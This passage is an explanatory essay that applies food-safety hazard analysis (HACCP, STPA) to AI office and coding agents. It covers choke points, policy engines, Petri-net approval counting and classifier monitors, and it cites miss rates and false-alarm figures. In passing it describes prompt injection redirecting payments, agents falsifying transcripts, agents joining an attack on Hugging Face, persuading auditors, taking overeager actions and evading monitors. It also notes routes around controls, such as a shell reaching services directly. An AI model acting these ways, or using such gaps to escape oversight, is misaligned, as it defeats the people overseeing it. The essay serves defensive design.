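The rule also lets companies avoid analysing every product from scratch. Food Safety News' *FDA issues final draft guidance to help businesses find and eliminate tampering* (2020) explains that the rule concerns vulnerable processes, whereas the agency's other rules under the 2011 law concern specific foods or hazards. The FDA had found four kinds of activity that signal a serious vulnerability: loading bulk liquids, storing liquids, adding secondary ingredients, and mixing. A company may use this list whatever it makes. A similar list for agents might begin with reading text that strangers can write and running code that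 nobody has checked.

The rule fits an office poorly in one respect. FDA's *Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration* (2019), a draft guide for companies, says the rule is aimed at attacks intended to cause wide-scale harm, rather than at disgruntled employees or fraud for profit. Even the agency's own example, the Aqlifoods worker, doesn't quite fit, because the worker was probably trying to damage the company. An office is much more likely to face fraud or a grudge than terrorism, so its hazard list should include both fraud and grudges.

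### Planted instructions and misaligned agents

The three questions also work well for planted instructions. Attackers' access varies widely across the things the office agent reads. Anyone can publish a web page or send an email, customers may be able to write into some fields of the customer database, and only employees can edit most of the shared folders. Testers can estimate an attacker's ability to succeed by planting harmless instructions and counting how often the agent follows them. An IBM developer whose agent handles bank transactions told Lee and colleagues that "every step" needed protection from prompt injection. A vulnerability assessment would at least show which steps to protect first.

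The question about harm is harder. An instruction planted in text the agent reads can send it on a different task, whereas malathion in a frozen pizza cannot change the order of the steps in the factory. The possible harm depends on every tool the agent can use after reading the text, so reading a train timetable could be as dangerous as reading a contract. A company can reduce the harm by taking tools away from an agent that reads public pages, but this also makes the agent less useful.

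A misaligned agent, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, corresponds to the inside attacker. This comparison lets the team ask what harm the agent could do with its existing access, without having to decide whether it would do any. A food company asks the same question about its own staff.

However, a food company can assume that nearly all its workers are honest and that some would report a poisoner. Hundreds of agents joined in the Hugging Face attack. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A company that relies on an agent's own records, or on a copy of the same model to check it, has weaker protection than a factory where people work side by side.

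The FDA notes that terrorist groups move to less protected targets when others become better protected. A capable agent might likewise try another route when one is blocked, so the team should repeat the vulnerability assessment after adding a control to see which route is now the easiest.

### Starting from the losses

The main alternative to listing hazards step by step is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation, rail and car making. It starts from the outcomes that a company cannot accept and works back to how they could come about:

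1. The team names the unacceptable losses and the states of the system that could lead to them. STPA calls these states hazards, so a typical hazard is "the agent has more permissions than its task needs".
2. It draws the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what information comes back.
3. For each command, or control action, it asks whether a hazard could follow if the command is missing, if someone gives it, if it comes at the wrong time, or if its effect lasts too long or ends too soon.
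4. It works out what could cause each of these unsafe control actions.

The employee's command to stop the office agent can go wrong in several ways. The employee might not give it while the agent is emailing the wrong clients, or might give it after the emails have gone. Even a command given without delay could do harm if it interrupts the agent halfway through moving a set of files. The team then looks for causes. Perhaps the employee was at lunch, the screen showed only that the agent was busy, or nobody had told the employee that stopping it was allowed. No component has failed in any of these cases, so a search for faulty components would find nothing.

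Two studies have applied STPA to agents inside AI companies. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyzes a research agent that works with a company's confidential code and might send it outside the company. The scenario came from an earlier paper that sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent inside a typical developer of frontier models (the most capable ones). They reconstructed this developer from public documents. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop the changes AI makes to the company's code and systems in time to prevent serious harm.

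| | Mylius | Carlucci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable losses | 6, of which 1 analysed | 6, with 2 in focus |
| Hazards | 18, of which 4 published and 1 analysed | 8 |
| Control actions | 4 shown in detail | 7 |
| Unsafe control actions | 4 worked through | 22 |
| Scenarios that could cause them | 4 published | About 250, condensed to about 30 |

The four scenarios in Mylius are quite different. In one, the security team detects a leak but delays the shutdown because managers want the research finished. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor that suspicious work is trustworthy. In the third, a bug causes a memory reset to fail. In the fourth, an agent keeps information between tasks in a way its designers did not foresee.

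The earlier safety case did not spell out several of the causes behind these scenarios. For instance, the security staff might lack the authority to overrule the research managers, and nobody might check that a memory reset had worked. These additions are useful, especially the one about authority, which no test of the model could reveal. But the earlier paper was meant only as a sketch, so finding gaps in it does not prove much. A fairer test would be to give another team the same number of hours to brainstorm and then compare the lists. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

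Ordinary software provides slightly better evidence. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and if the company had known about these from the start, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This judgement benefits from hindsight, but the incidents did happen.

Carlucci and colleagues looked for dangers that tests of the model alone would miss. In one of the unsafe control actions they identified, a safety team stops the agent only after it has produced something harmful. The cause might be a slow approval procedure or a warning that sits in a queue. One delay they examined was a 30-minute lag in monitoring, during which an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions.

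They also used a related method to check published safety frameworks for missing responsibilities, and found four control actions with no named person or team to carry them out, including pausing or restricting a model. With a second related method, they examined how safeguards weaken through normal use. For example, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation next to its code tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

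All these findings are plausible, but they come from public documents, and the researchers did not confirm that any of the problems occur in a real company. If a name is missing from a published framework, the company may simply not have published it.

### What STPA does to the length of the list

STPA still requires enumeration, but at a level where part of the list is short enough to finish. Asking four questions about each of seven control actions gives 28 questions, however many tasks the agent accepts. If the office agent's team identified three actions for each of the agent's twelve tools, it would have 36 actions and 144 questions, which is a few days' work. An unanswered question in a table is also easier to notice than a hazard that nobody mentioned at a brainstorming session.

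The answers are still open-ended. One of the 22 unsafe control actions that Carlucci and colleagues list is the agent running shell commands beyond the scope of its task. This covers every such command, including one that deletes drafts during a lawsuit, but it does not help a monitor recognise one. For that, the team has to list contexts and causes, and the numbers grow quickly. The 22 unsafe control actions led to about 250 scenarios, or roughly 11 each. A language model wrote the scenarios, and another instance of it sorted them into the 30 or so general types. The researchers describe the result as a set of candidates rather than a complete list.

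The method also doesn't guarantee that the short lists at the top are complete. Mylius assumes that earlier threat modelling has produced the 18 hazards. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures and arrive at different hazards. A team that forgot to include a loss could analyse everything else carefully and still not cover that loss. Still, it is much easier to agree on half a dozen outcomes that a company cannot accept than on everything an office agent might do.

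STPA can partly account for hazards that plan. One of the 30 general causes is actively misleading feedback, which would cover an agent that falsifies its records, but someone still has to think of the particular deception. The method for studying how safeguards weaken is more seriously limited because it assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately evades monitoring would break that assumption.

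STPA also helps less with the second stage of hazard analysis. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their findings by severity and likelihood because the data they needed on how often things go wrong are not public. They note that catastrophic loss of control has no past cases. Mylius suggests setting priorities by tracing each unsafe control action back to the losses that matter most. This addresses severity, but a company would still have to estimate likelihood from its own logs.

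For the office agent, it makes sense to start with STPA and use HACCP-style tables for tasks that recur in much the same form, such as paying invoices. This judgement is based on how the methods work, since nobody has compared them on the same agent. Carlucci and colleagues do not mention HACCP among the methods they rejected. But they object to HAZOP, a similar method used in chemical plants, partly because it assumes well-defined steps with a clear purpose, and that objection also applies to HACCP.

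### What AI developers do

The IBM developers described a much less formal approach than either method. Nine of the 35 told Lee and colleagues that agents were too new for their organisation to have established practices or clear responsibilities, so they relied on their own judgement and on experience with other kinds of software. One complained of having no senior colleagues to ask, because so few people had built agents before.

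Most of the concerns they raised were about the product itself. Inaccurate output came up in 19 interviews, actions that nobody could explain or trace in 16, and leaks of confidential or personal information in 14. The researchers grouped the concerns into ten risks specific to agents and compared them with the AI Risk Atlas, an existing catalogue. The catalogue fully covered seven. From their experience building agents, the interviewees added three that it did not fully cover: agents that break their own rules, errors that build up from step to step, and delays that build up in the same way.

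In HACCP, severity means how badly the food could hurt the person who eats it. The developers also considered severity when they ranked risks, but they more often had the product in mind. Fourteen gave priority to risks that would make the agent worse at its task, 13 to those that would put users off, and 12 to failures after release. Eleven considered legal compliance. They gave much less attention to wider harms such as job losses.

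The developers based their estimates of likelihood largely on confidence in the technology. One ranked the risk of incorrect function calls low because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore". That may be true of the tasks the team has tried, but a count of errors on known cases would be stronger evidence.

Such a count is often impossible. Ten developers had difficulty assessing risks, partly because they lacked correct answers to compare with. One who worked on a legal agent saw almost no way to tell whether its output was right. The invoice agent can be tested on 1,000 old invoices only because every invoice has a correct amount. Most of what the office agent writes has no correct answer to check against.

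Responsibility was another weak point. Fifteen developers said they had little control over risks in components that other teams had built, or saw those risks as someone else's job. This matters because harmful combinations often arise where one team's component meets another's. NACMCF's advice to assemble a team from different disciplines would help and requires few resources.

The interviews give a good picture of how some developers think, but all 35 interviewees worked for one company and had already dealt with agent risks, so teams elsewhere may well be less careful. The interviewees had also filled in a questionnaire that listed risks from the Atlas, and might have named fewer without that prompting.

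OpenAI begins at the other end, with the worst outcomes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers foreseeable risks of severe harm. These include a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The company identifies such risks through a "holistic risk assessment", using its own research and, where appropriate, advice from outside experts, industry bodies and governments. The result is four categories:

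- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections
- loss of control.

Within these categories, OpenAI develops threat models and scenarios, then tests whether a model has the abilities each one requires. It estimates severity and probability for every category except manipulation, where its method is at an early stage. Results fall into three tiers of capability. The company has sometimes treated a model as having reached a higher tier when it could not rule that out. This is sensible, because a test can easily miss an ability that users later discover.

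The process has the same two stages as a HACCP hazard analysis, and it starts from losses as STPA does. The framework leaves out how the experts get from a category to a list of scenarios, and how they would notice that one was missing. In 2025, Mylius made the same criticism of the leading companies' frameworks, which mentioned workshops and expert discussions but no systematic method. OpenAI refers to "structured processes" for finding risks but does not describe them, so an outsider cannot judge how thorough they are.

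The framework was not meant for everyday office work. The harm from a leaked price list or a deleted folder of evidence is far below its threshold of $1 billion, so the company that uses the agent has to find those hazards itself.

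## Choosing the points where control is essential

Once the team knows which hazards belong in the plan, it has to choose the critical control points. Codex Alimentarius provides a worksheet with four questions for this, which the team answers for each significant hazard at each step:

1. Can prerequisite programmes, such as cleaning, control the hazard well enough here? If so, this is not a critical control point.
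2. Does a specific control for the hazard exist at this step? If not, the team moves on to later steps.
3. Will a later step remove the hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level? If so, the later step should be the critical control point.
4. Can this step do that? If so, it is a critical control point. If not, the team has to change the step, the process or the product.

For the invoice agent's payment step, the answers depend on the hazard.

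| Question | Hidden text redirects the payment | The agent pays twice after a time-out | A fraudster has changed the account on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are prerequisite programmes enough? | No, the agent has to be able to pay | No, time-outs will still happen | No, some employees have to be able to edit the file |
| 2. Does a control exist here? | Yes, a program can compare the account with the one on file | Yes, the payment system can reject an invoice number it has already paid | No, the false account matches the file |
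| 3. Will a later step deal with it? | No, only the ledger entry follows | No | No |
| 4. Can this step deal with it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | Critical control point | Critical control point | Change the process |

Following the worksheet, the team would move on from question 2 in the last column, but the ledger entry comes too late to help. The company could add a step where control is possible by requiring someone to phone the supplier, on a number already on file, before new bank details take effect.

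Question 3 keeps the list short. The agent may misread 1,250.00 as 125,000 at step 2, but a comparison with the purchase order just before payment would catch the error. The agent already compares bank accounts at step 4, but if the language model then fills in the payment form, hidden text could change the account number, so the comparison should happen when the payment is released.

NACMCF calls a decision tree "merely a tool" and no substitute for expert knowledge. *CCP Decision Tree*, which presents a version derived from the committee's, warns that relying on the tree alone may lead to errors. McEntire, in *Beyond HACCP and Preventive Controls*, objects more broadly that yes-or-no answers do not direct a company's effort towards its greatest risks. The tree's four questions get the same answers for a $40 payment as for a $400,000 one. The criticism is fair, but the company can still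 set different limits for the two payments once it has chosen the step.

### From a line to a graph

To answer Question 3, the team has to know which steps come later. The general office agent chooses its own steps, so their order isn't fixed. The idea behind the question still works, because a control point is useful if the harm can't happen without passing through it.

The team can draw the agent's possible actions as a graph, with a dot for each action and an arrow wherever one action can follow another. One dot, *s*, stands for the instruction, and another, *h*, for the harm. A set of control points *C* covers the harm if every route from *s* to *h* passes through at least one member of *C*. To test this, the team deletes the points in *C* and checks whether any route from *s* to *h* remains. If none does, *C* is what graph theorists call a vertex cut.

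The test is fast because a computer follows arrows instead of listing routes. If any of the twelve tools can run after any other, or after itself, there are 144 arrows between tools and at most 24 more connecting them to the instruction and the harm. The same graph contains about 62 billion ten-step routes.

Suppose the harm is that money leaves the company's account without authority. The team might draw three routes:

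- instruction → payment tool → money leaves
- instruction → browser → bank's website → money leaves
- instruction → email → bank employee → money leaves

Guarding the payment tool leaves the website and the email open. These three routes have no intermediate step in common, so the team needs at least three control points. (Menger's theorem gives the general rule: the smallest number of points that cuts every route equals the largest number of routes that share no intermediate step.)

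Including the bank's side in the process diagram makes it possible to choose a better control point. All three routes end with the bank releasing a transfer, so the company could ask the bank to phone a named employee before releasing anything above $5,000. A single control point outside the agent would then cover every large transfer.

The test works only for routes drawn on the graph. The office agent also has an electronic signature tool and could use it to sign a direct debit mandate that lets another company collect the money. The bank might not phone anyone about that. A shell with network access is worse, because an accurate graph would have arrows from it to almost every harm.

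### A few shared exits

An office agent affects the outside world through much the same actions whether it is booking a flight, answering a complaint or chasing a debt. Five kinds of action account for most of the serious harm it could do.

| Exit | How the office agent can reach it | Where a control could go |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Payment tool, bank's website, email to the bank | The bank's release of the transfer |
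| Outgoing messages | Email, team chat, web forms, shared files | A gateway that can hold messages to outsiders |
| Deletion | Files, shell, customer database | Storage that keeps deleted items for a month |
| Software release | Shell, code-hosting website | A release system that accepts only approved versions |
| Use of credentials | Any tool that logs in somewhere | A separate program that holds the passwords |

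A team that controls these exits does not have to foresee every task. A new task adds an exit only if it comes with a new tool or new access, so the work grows with the agent's tools and access rather than with the range of tasks. This is the strongest argument that HACCP could scale to an agent that accepts any instruction.

In NACMCF's beef patty example, cooking is the critical control point for a wide variety of patties. Software also has suitable places for such controls. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes the boundaries between an agent's components as "natural choke points for safety checks". In the chapter's example, an agent looks after the power systems of a fleet of vehicles. A gateway validates the agent's commands and can simulate their effects before anything happens to a vehicle.

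Shared exits are also busy. Nearly all the messages that pass through the email exit are harmless, so even a check with a low false-alarm rate would annoy people every day.

A check at the exit may also have too little information. When the agent emailed a client some prices from a competitor's confidential list, nothing in the email showed where they came from. The check needs a record of the agent's earlier actions to detect the leak.

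### Rules over the whole sequence

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes rules that take that record into account. Ordinary access control considers only which agent is acting and the type of action, so it would miss the leak. The paper's solution is a policy engine, a program between the agent and its tools that evaluates each proposed action before it runs.

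Each rule is a function

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent, P the sequence of steps it has taken so far, s* the action it proposes, and Σ a record that covers all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision. This excludes a rule that simply asks another language model for its opinion, although the engine can treat such an opinion as one more step in P.

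Suppose the company labels its files from 0 for public to 5 for secret, and the price list is a 4. Under the paper's rule against leaks, the score for sending anything outside the company is the highest label the agent has read so far, divided by the highest possible label. The email to the client therefore scores 4/5, or 0.8. The engine only has to store the highest label read, so it does not need to reread the history each time.

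This rule would catch the leak but also harmless emails, because it depends on what the agent has read rather than on what it writes. If the agent had opened the price list first, a message about lunch would score 0.8, and so would an email that sent the competitor its own prices.

The paper's information-barrier rule is more precise. It gives a score of 1 if the agent has read data from one side of a named barrier and the proposed action involves the other side. But the company has to define the barriers, and 20 clients who all compete with one another would make 190 pairs.

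The engine combines the scores from all the rules:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

Two rules that score 0.2 and 0.5 give a combined score of 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Depending on the combined score, the engine allows the action, pauses it (for example, to ask a person), or blocks it and ends the task.

The formula gives the probability of breaking at least one rule only if the rules are independent, and rules about similar leaks probably aren't. Small scores also add up. Twenty rules that each score 0.05 give a total of 0.64, which might block an action that no single rule gives much reason to stop. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that companies first run new rules without enforcing them, to see which actions they would have blocked.

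The paper reports no experiments. Kyvvu, a company where Kaptein and Khan work, has built a version of the engine, but it treats the scores as rough measures of severity because nobody has yet compared them with actual violations. The framework also assumes that agents do not study the rules and plan around them. The paper, published in March 2026, calls this assumption reasonable for current agents but fragile. The assumption became harder to accept in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

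One of the paper's sample rules has a simpler weakness. It stops a high-risk agent from acting outside the organisation unless a human approval appears among its earlier steps. Taken literally, the rule would let a single approval cover every later email and payment in the task.

### Approvals that the agent uses up

Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, solve this by making each approval valid for only one action. They count approvals with a Petri net, a diagram that models how actions consume and produce resources.

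A Petri net has places, which hold marks, and transitions, which represent actions. Arrows connect places to transitions and transitions to places. A transition can fire only if every place with an arrow into it holds enough marks. When it fires, it removes those marks and adds new ones to the places its outgoing arrows lead to. For each place p and transition t,

M′(p) = M(p) − Pre(p, t) + Post(p, t)

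where M(p) is the number of marks in the place before the action, M′(p) the number afterwards, Pre(p, t) the number the action takes out, and Post(p, t) the number it puts in. (The usual word for a mark is "token", but that also means a unit of text in a language model.)

For payments, the net needs a place called "approved". Each approval by a person adds one mark to it, and each payment removes one. The place starts empty and can't hold fewer than zero marks, so the number of payments can never exceed the number of approvals. After three approvals and three payments, a fourth payment can't go ahead without another approval, even if a planted instruction has led the model to request it. A mark can also carry a digital fingerprint of the approved item, so the agent can't use the approval for one invoice to pay another.

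Each tool call that the model proposes has to pass four checks:

1. It corresponds to a transition in the net.
2. A separate validator accepts its details, for example because the recipient is on an approved list.
3. The net holds the marks that the transition needs.
4. A supervisor permits it.

The supervisor blocks actions that look safe now but could lead to trouble through events that nobody can block, such as an incident or the result of a tool call. Its builders work out which actions to block in advance by listing every state the net can reach and deleting the forbidden ones. They then delete any state from which an event that can't be blocked leads to a deleted state, and any from which the agent can no longer finish, repeating this step until there is nothing left to delete. The supervisor permits only actions that lead to the remaining states.

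Gu and Zhu apply the method to an agent that tests, scans and releases software, using a net with 20 places and 18 transitions. The forbidden states are those in which the agent has published a release during a freeze. In one design, a rollout went live automatically once it started. The calculation showed that no safe supervisor could permit any release under this design, because an incident might freeze releases during a rollout. Splitting the rollout into a staging step and a publishing step solved the problem, and 30 of the 32 reachable states were then safe. Codex's question 4 would lead to the same remedy, because the original process had no step late enough to stop the release.

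Another simulation tested prompt injection. A script played the agent, and an injected instruction made it try to deploy at once with a probability of 0 to 50%. The script also had a 15% chance of proposing a legitimate action too early. There were 10,000 runs at each setting. Without any check, about 15% of runs ended in an unauthorised deployment even with no attack, because of the script's own early requests. Classifiers that missed 10% or 30% of the injected requests reduced the damage from attacks but could not stop those early requests. The Petri net permitted no unauthorised deployments at any setting and completed every task, but it refused about 1.5 harmless, premature requests per run.

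The zero follows from the design. A deployment needs a mark that only an approval can supply, so the 10,000 runs could hardly have produced any other result. The test involved no language model, every review ended in approval, and no incident occurred. It therefore gives no evidence of how often a real model would follow the injected instruction, or whether it would stop trying after a refusal.

Refusals also cost money, because the model has to run again after each one. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of trying to deploy whenever it has run the tests but not the security scan. By the paper's calculation, the most permissive safe supervisor then causes about 4.4 extra refusals per run. Requiring the agent to run the scan first reduces this to 1.2, so a stricter rule can cause fewer refusals. It does so here only if the chance of a premature request is above 43/60, or about 72%.

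The net controls which actions happen, in what order and how often, but a permitted call may still carry a secret. Gu and Zhu acknowledge this as the main limit of their method. The email with the competitor's prices would go out if the net allowed the agent to write to that client and the validator accepted the message. The net also cannot prevent harm when a person approves a malicious patch.

The proof of safety also assumes that every consequential action goes through the net. If the agent can reach the deployment service directly from a shell, it can bypass all four checks. This is the same problem as the unguarded routes to the bank. The paper's remedies are sandboxing and a trusted program that holds the credentials.

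Nobody could draw a net of everything an office agent might do, but a small net covering only the exits may be enough. A place that counts approvals doesn't need a list of all possible states, so a company could attach one to payments and another to bulk deletions. For outgoing messages, where the danger is mostly in the content, it could use Kaptein and colleagues' labels. This combination seems sensible, but neither paper tests it.

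### Harms with no such point

Bad advice reaches the user through one step, the agent's answer, but there is often no useful way to control that step. Suppose an employee asks whether the company can reclaim the tax on a purchase, and the agent confidently gives the wrong answer. Every route to the harm passes through that answer, so it meets the graph test for a critical control point. But a critical control point must also be a step where someone can apply control, and only a person or program that knows the tax rules could tell that the answer was wrong.

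Other damage builds up gradually. Suppose the agent merges duplicate customer records 10,000 times a year and gets one merge in 200 wrong. By the end of the year, about 50 records will combine two different customers. No single merge is important enough to justify a pause. Kaptein and colleagues list gradual drift as an open problem because each step can score below the threshold while the total damage grows.

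Foods that people eat raw present a similar difficulty. As Food Safety Magazine explains, a process that killed most of the pathogens on fresh produce would usually make it unsaleable. The industry, government and universities therefore developed Good Agricultural Practices, which aim to make contamination less likely rather than remove it afterwards.

William Sperber, a microbiologist whom Howard Bauman had hired at Pillsbury, made this a general criticism in *HACCP does not work from Farm to Table* (2005). He argued that HACCP's success in food processing had created false expectations for the rest of the supply chain. Many steps there have no definitive critical control point, so most of the useful measures are prerequisite programmes. *The Festering Fraud Behind Food Safety Reform* (Food Safety News, 2009) quotes Sperber as saying it is "not an accident" that HACCP arose in processing,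 where companies can cook, dry or acidify food. The article, a fierce attack on US meat regulation, applies his argument to slaughterhouses, where the meat is raw both coming in and going out.

Others were more hopeful. NACMCF had endorsed HACCP "from harvest to consumption" in 1997. The National Academies, which advise the US government, recommended studying where contamination is most likely, as a basis for identifying critical control points. Codex Alimentarius accepts that HACCP is not always feasible on farms but says farms can still use some of its principles.

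US regulators broadened the method for food manufacturers. Penn State Extension's *Understanding FSMA* traces the change to the 2011 food-safety law, which requires manufacturers to write plans based on "preventive controls". According to the International Fresh Produce Association's *The Building Blocks of a Food Safety Program*, these plans cover every significant hazard, including those that can't be quantified, with controls at critical control points and elsewhere. This is consistent with much of Sperber's point, because it keeps the hazard analysis without requiring a critical control point for every hazard. The same compromise would suit agents, which can have serious hazards that no check at an exit would catch.

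Petfood Industry's *HACCP* (2015) goes further, arguing that a critical control point could rarely have prevented the recent major incidents at HACCP-certified plants. This is partly to be expected if critical control points work, because the incidents they prevent never make the news. But Sperber also blamed most safety failures on poor sanitary design and cleaning, so the general conditions in a plant deserve as much attention as critical control points such as the oven.

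### Prerequisite programmes for agents

According to Codex Alimentarius, prerequisite programmes generally make many hazards less likely without being specific to any of them. A plant that misses a critical limit at a critical control point has to deal with the food, but when a prerequisite programme lapses, it usually only has to fix the procedure.

The same distinction helps sort an agent's controls. If the agent makes a payment without approval, someone has to trace that payment, so approval belongs at a critical control point. If the agent keeps access to an old folder for a week, someone should remove the access, but the week's work is probably fine, so access reviews are a prerequisite programme.

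NACMCF's list of common programmes and the measures that Nowaczyk recommends for agents match fairly well.

| In a food plant | For an agent |
|---|---|
| A layout that keeps raw and cooked food apart | Narrow permissions and isolated environments for risky work |
| Approved suppliers | Approved models, tools and sources of information |
| Written specifications for ingredients | Fixed formats for tool calls, which a program checks |
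| Cleaning | Removing old or unreliable material from the agent's memory |
| Lot codes and recall procedures | Logs that let investigators replay what the agent did |
| Staff training | Training employees to question the agent's answers |

Nowaczyk adds two measures with no obvious counterpart in NACMCF's list. Budgets and stopping rules prevent an agent from running indefinitely, and simulation lets it try an action before carrying it out.

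These programmes offer some protection against harms that have no critical control point. An agent that always links to the tax rule it relied on makes bad advice easier to catch, provided the employee follows the link. For the customer records, someone could check 50 merges a month. If one merge in 200 is wrong, a month's sample has a 22% chance of containing a mistake (1 − 0.995^50), and a year's samples have a 95% chance. The company would probably discover the problem, though perhaps only after dozens of customers were affected, so it should also keep the original records.

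Prerequisite programmes can also reduce the number of critical control points, because removing a permission removes arrows from the graph. If the agent has no password for the bank's website and the bank ignores instructions sent by email, two of the three routes to the money disappear. The team can then concentrate on the payment tool, although it still has to deal with the direct debits.

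## Setting limits, monitoring them and responding to a breach

At each critical control point, the team has to set a limit, choose a way to monitor it and decide in advance what to do about a breach. The patty plant measures heat because tests for bacteria are slow and, as NACMCF warns, inadequate sampling can create "a false sense of security". A plant can also measure heat continuously. In canning, a chart records the temperature in the retort (the pressure cooker that sterilises the cans) throughout each run, and workers hold back the batch if the chart shows too little heat.

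An agent is easier to inspect than a patty in one respect, because a program can read every tool call before it runs, with no need for sampling, whereas nobody can see bacteria. But agents have no stable relation between something measurable and the harm, like the one between heat and bacterial death. No experiment could show that emails under 200 words are safe, for example. Some of an agent's limits therefore concern things a program can count or look up, while others depend on a model's judgement of whether an action is acceptable.

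### Countable limits

The general office agent might have limits like these (the figures are only illustrative):

| What the program counts or looks up | Limit | Harm that stays within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | $5,000 per payment, $20,000 per day | A $900 payment to a fraudster |
| Recipients | Ten per message, all in the contacts list | A secret sent to a genuine client |
| Records deleted | 50 per task | The one record that a court will ask for |
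| Websites | 200 approved sites | Planted instructions in a comment on an approved site |

A program applies such limits in milliseconds and in the same way every time, and a persuasive message can't change the result. The program needs to keep running totals to enforce the daily limit, without which an agent could send $60,000 in twelve payments of $5,000.

Running totals also give early warning. NACMCF wants monitoring to reveal a trend towards loss of control, so workers can adjust the process before it breaches a limit. An agent that has deleted 40 records in one task could likewise pause and ask whether the employee expected so many.

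Numerical limits for an agent are harder to justify than a cooking temperature. A company might see that no task last year deleted more than 30 records and set the limit at 50, which would interrupt almost nobody. But 49 wrong deletions would be within the limit and still do harm. Because a deletion limit only caps the damage, rather than making the result safe as the cooking limit does for the patties, the company has to decide how much damage it could bear.

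Not every cap on an agent concerns safety. NACMCF distinguishes critical limits from operational limits, which plants set for reasons other than safety. A cap on an agent's computing costs is mostly operational. It stops an expensive loop, but it would not stop the agent from leaking a file, because that costs almost nothing.

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, gives a checklist for deciding which rules a program can enforce while an agent is running. The best candidates are precise rules that need little judgement, in cases where the program has the relevant facts before the agent acts and a mistake would be hard to undo. Koch's example is a purchasing agent. A program can easily check that a supplier is on the approved list, or that a person has approved any purchase above €5,000. It can't check that the agent ranks suppliers fairly, so Koch leaves that to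 the design of the ranking, audits and human review.

The checklist seems sound, though Koch has not tested it on a working agent. It also comes with a useful warning against turning a broad requirement into a misleading rule of thumb. For example, a company could replace "rank suppliers fairly" with "give no supplier more than 30% of orders", which is easy to count but doesn't require fair ranking.

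Coding agents already have limits of this kind. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the sandbox around Codex, the company's coding agent. The sandbox sets where the agent can write, whether it can reach the network and which locations stay protected.

### Judged limits and false alarms

Counting actions would not have stopped the office agent from emailing one client's prices to another. A second model could read the email and the earlier steps, score the risk from 0 to 1, and block anything above 0.7. Unlike a temperature reading, the score is only the model's estimate, and rewording the email might change it. To find out how well the 0.7 limit works, the company has to test it on actions it already knows to be harmful or harmless and count the misses and false alarms.

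Even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. The check catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

10 × 0.90 = 9 harmful actions caught

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

About one alarm in 1,100 is real. At one minute per alarm, review takes 167 hours a day, which is full-time work for 21 people. The reviewers would probably stop reading carefully long before they reached a real alarm. One harmful action a day still gets through.

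In general, the share of alarms that are real is

hs / (hs + (1 − h)f)

where h is the share of actions that are harmful, s the share of harmful actions that the check catches, and f the share of harmless actions that it flags. When h is this small, a better catch rate hardly changes the reviewers' workload. A check that caught all ten harmful actions would still bury them among 10,000 false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100, and roughly one alarm in 12 would be real.

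The company can also send fewer actions to the check. If countable rules settle most cases and only 72,000 of the million actions need a judgement, the 1% rate produces about 720 false alarms. This works only if the harmful actions are among the 72,000.

### Error rates in coding agents

The best public figures come from coding agents, whose developers have begun to replace human approval with approval by a model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the check in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The check allows tools that can't change anything and edits inside the project folder, which users can review and reverse. Other actions go to a classifier, a separate model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The classifier does not read the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision, or the tools' output, which might contain planted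 instructions.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that favours blocking. If it flags an action, it checks it again with longer reasoning. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had done more than the user authorised ("overeager" actions) and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside.

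| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick look only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both looks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through about 11% of the overeager actions that the quick look had caught. If ten of a million actions were harmful, the quick look alone would catch nine and raise 85,000 false alarms, while using both would catch eight and raise 4,000. The second look is worthwhile for most users, though perhaps not for someone whose agent can delete a production database.

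The 17% is based on about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly counted the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite their history.

In Codex, OpenAI's equivalent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

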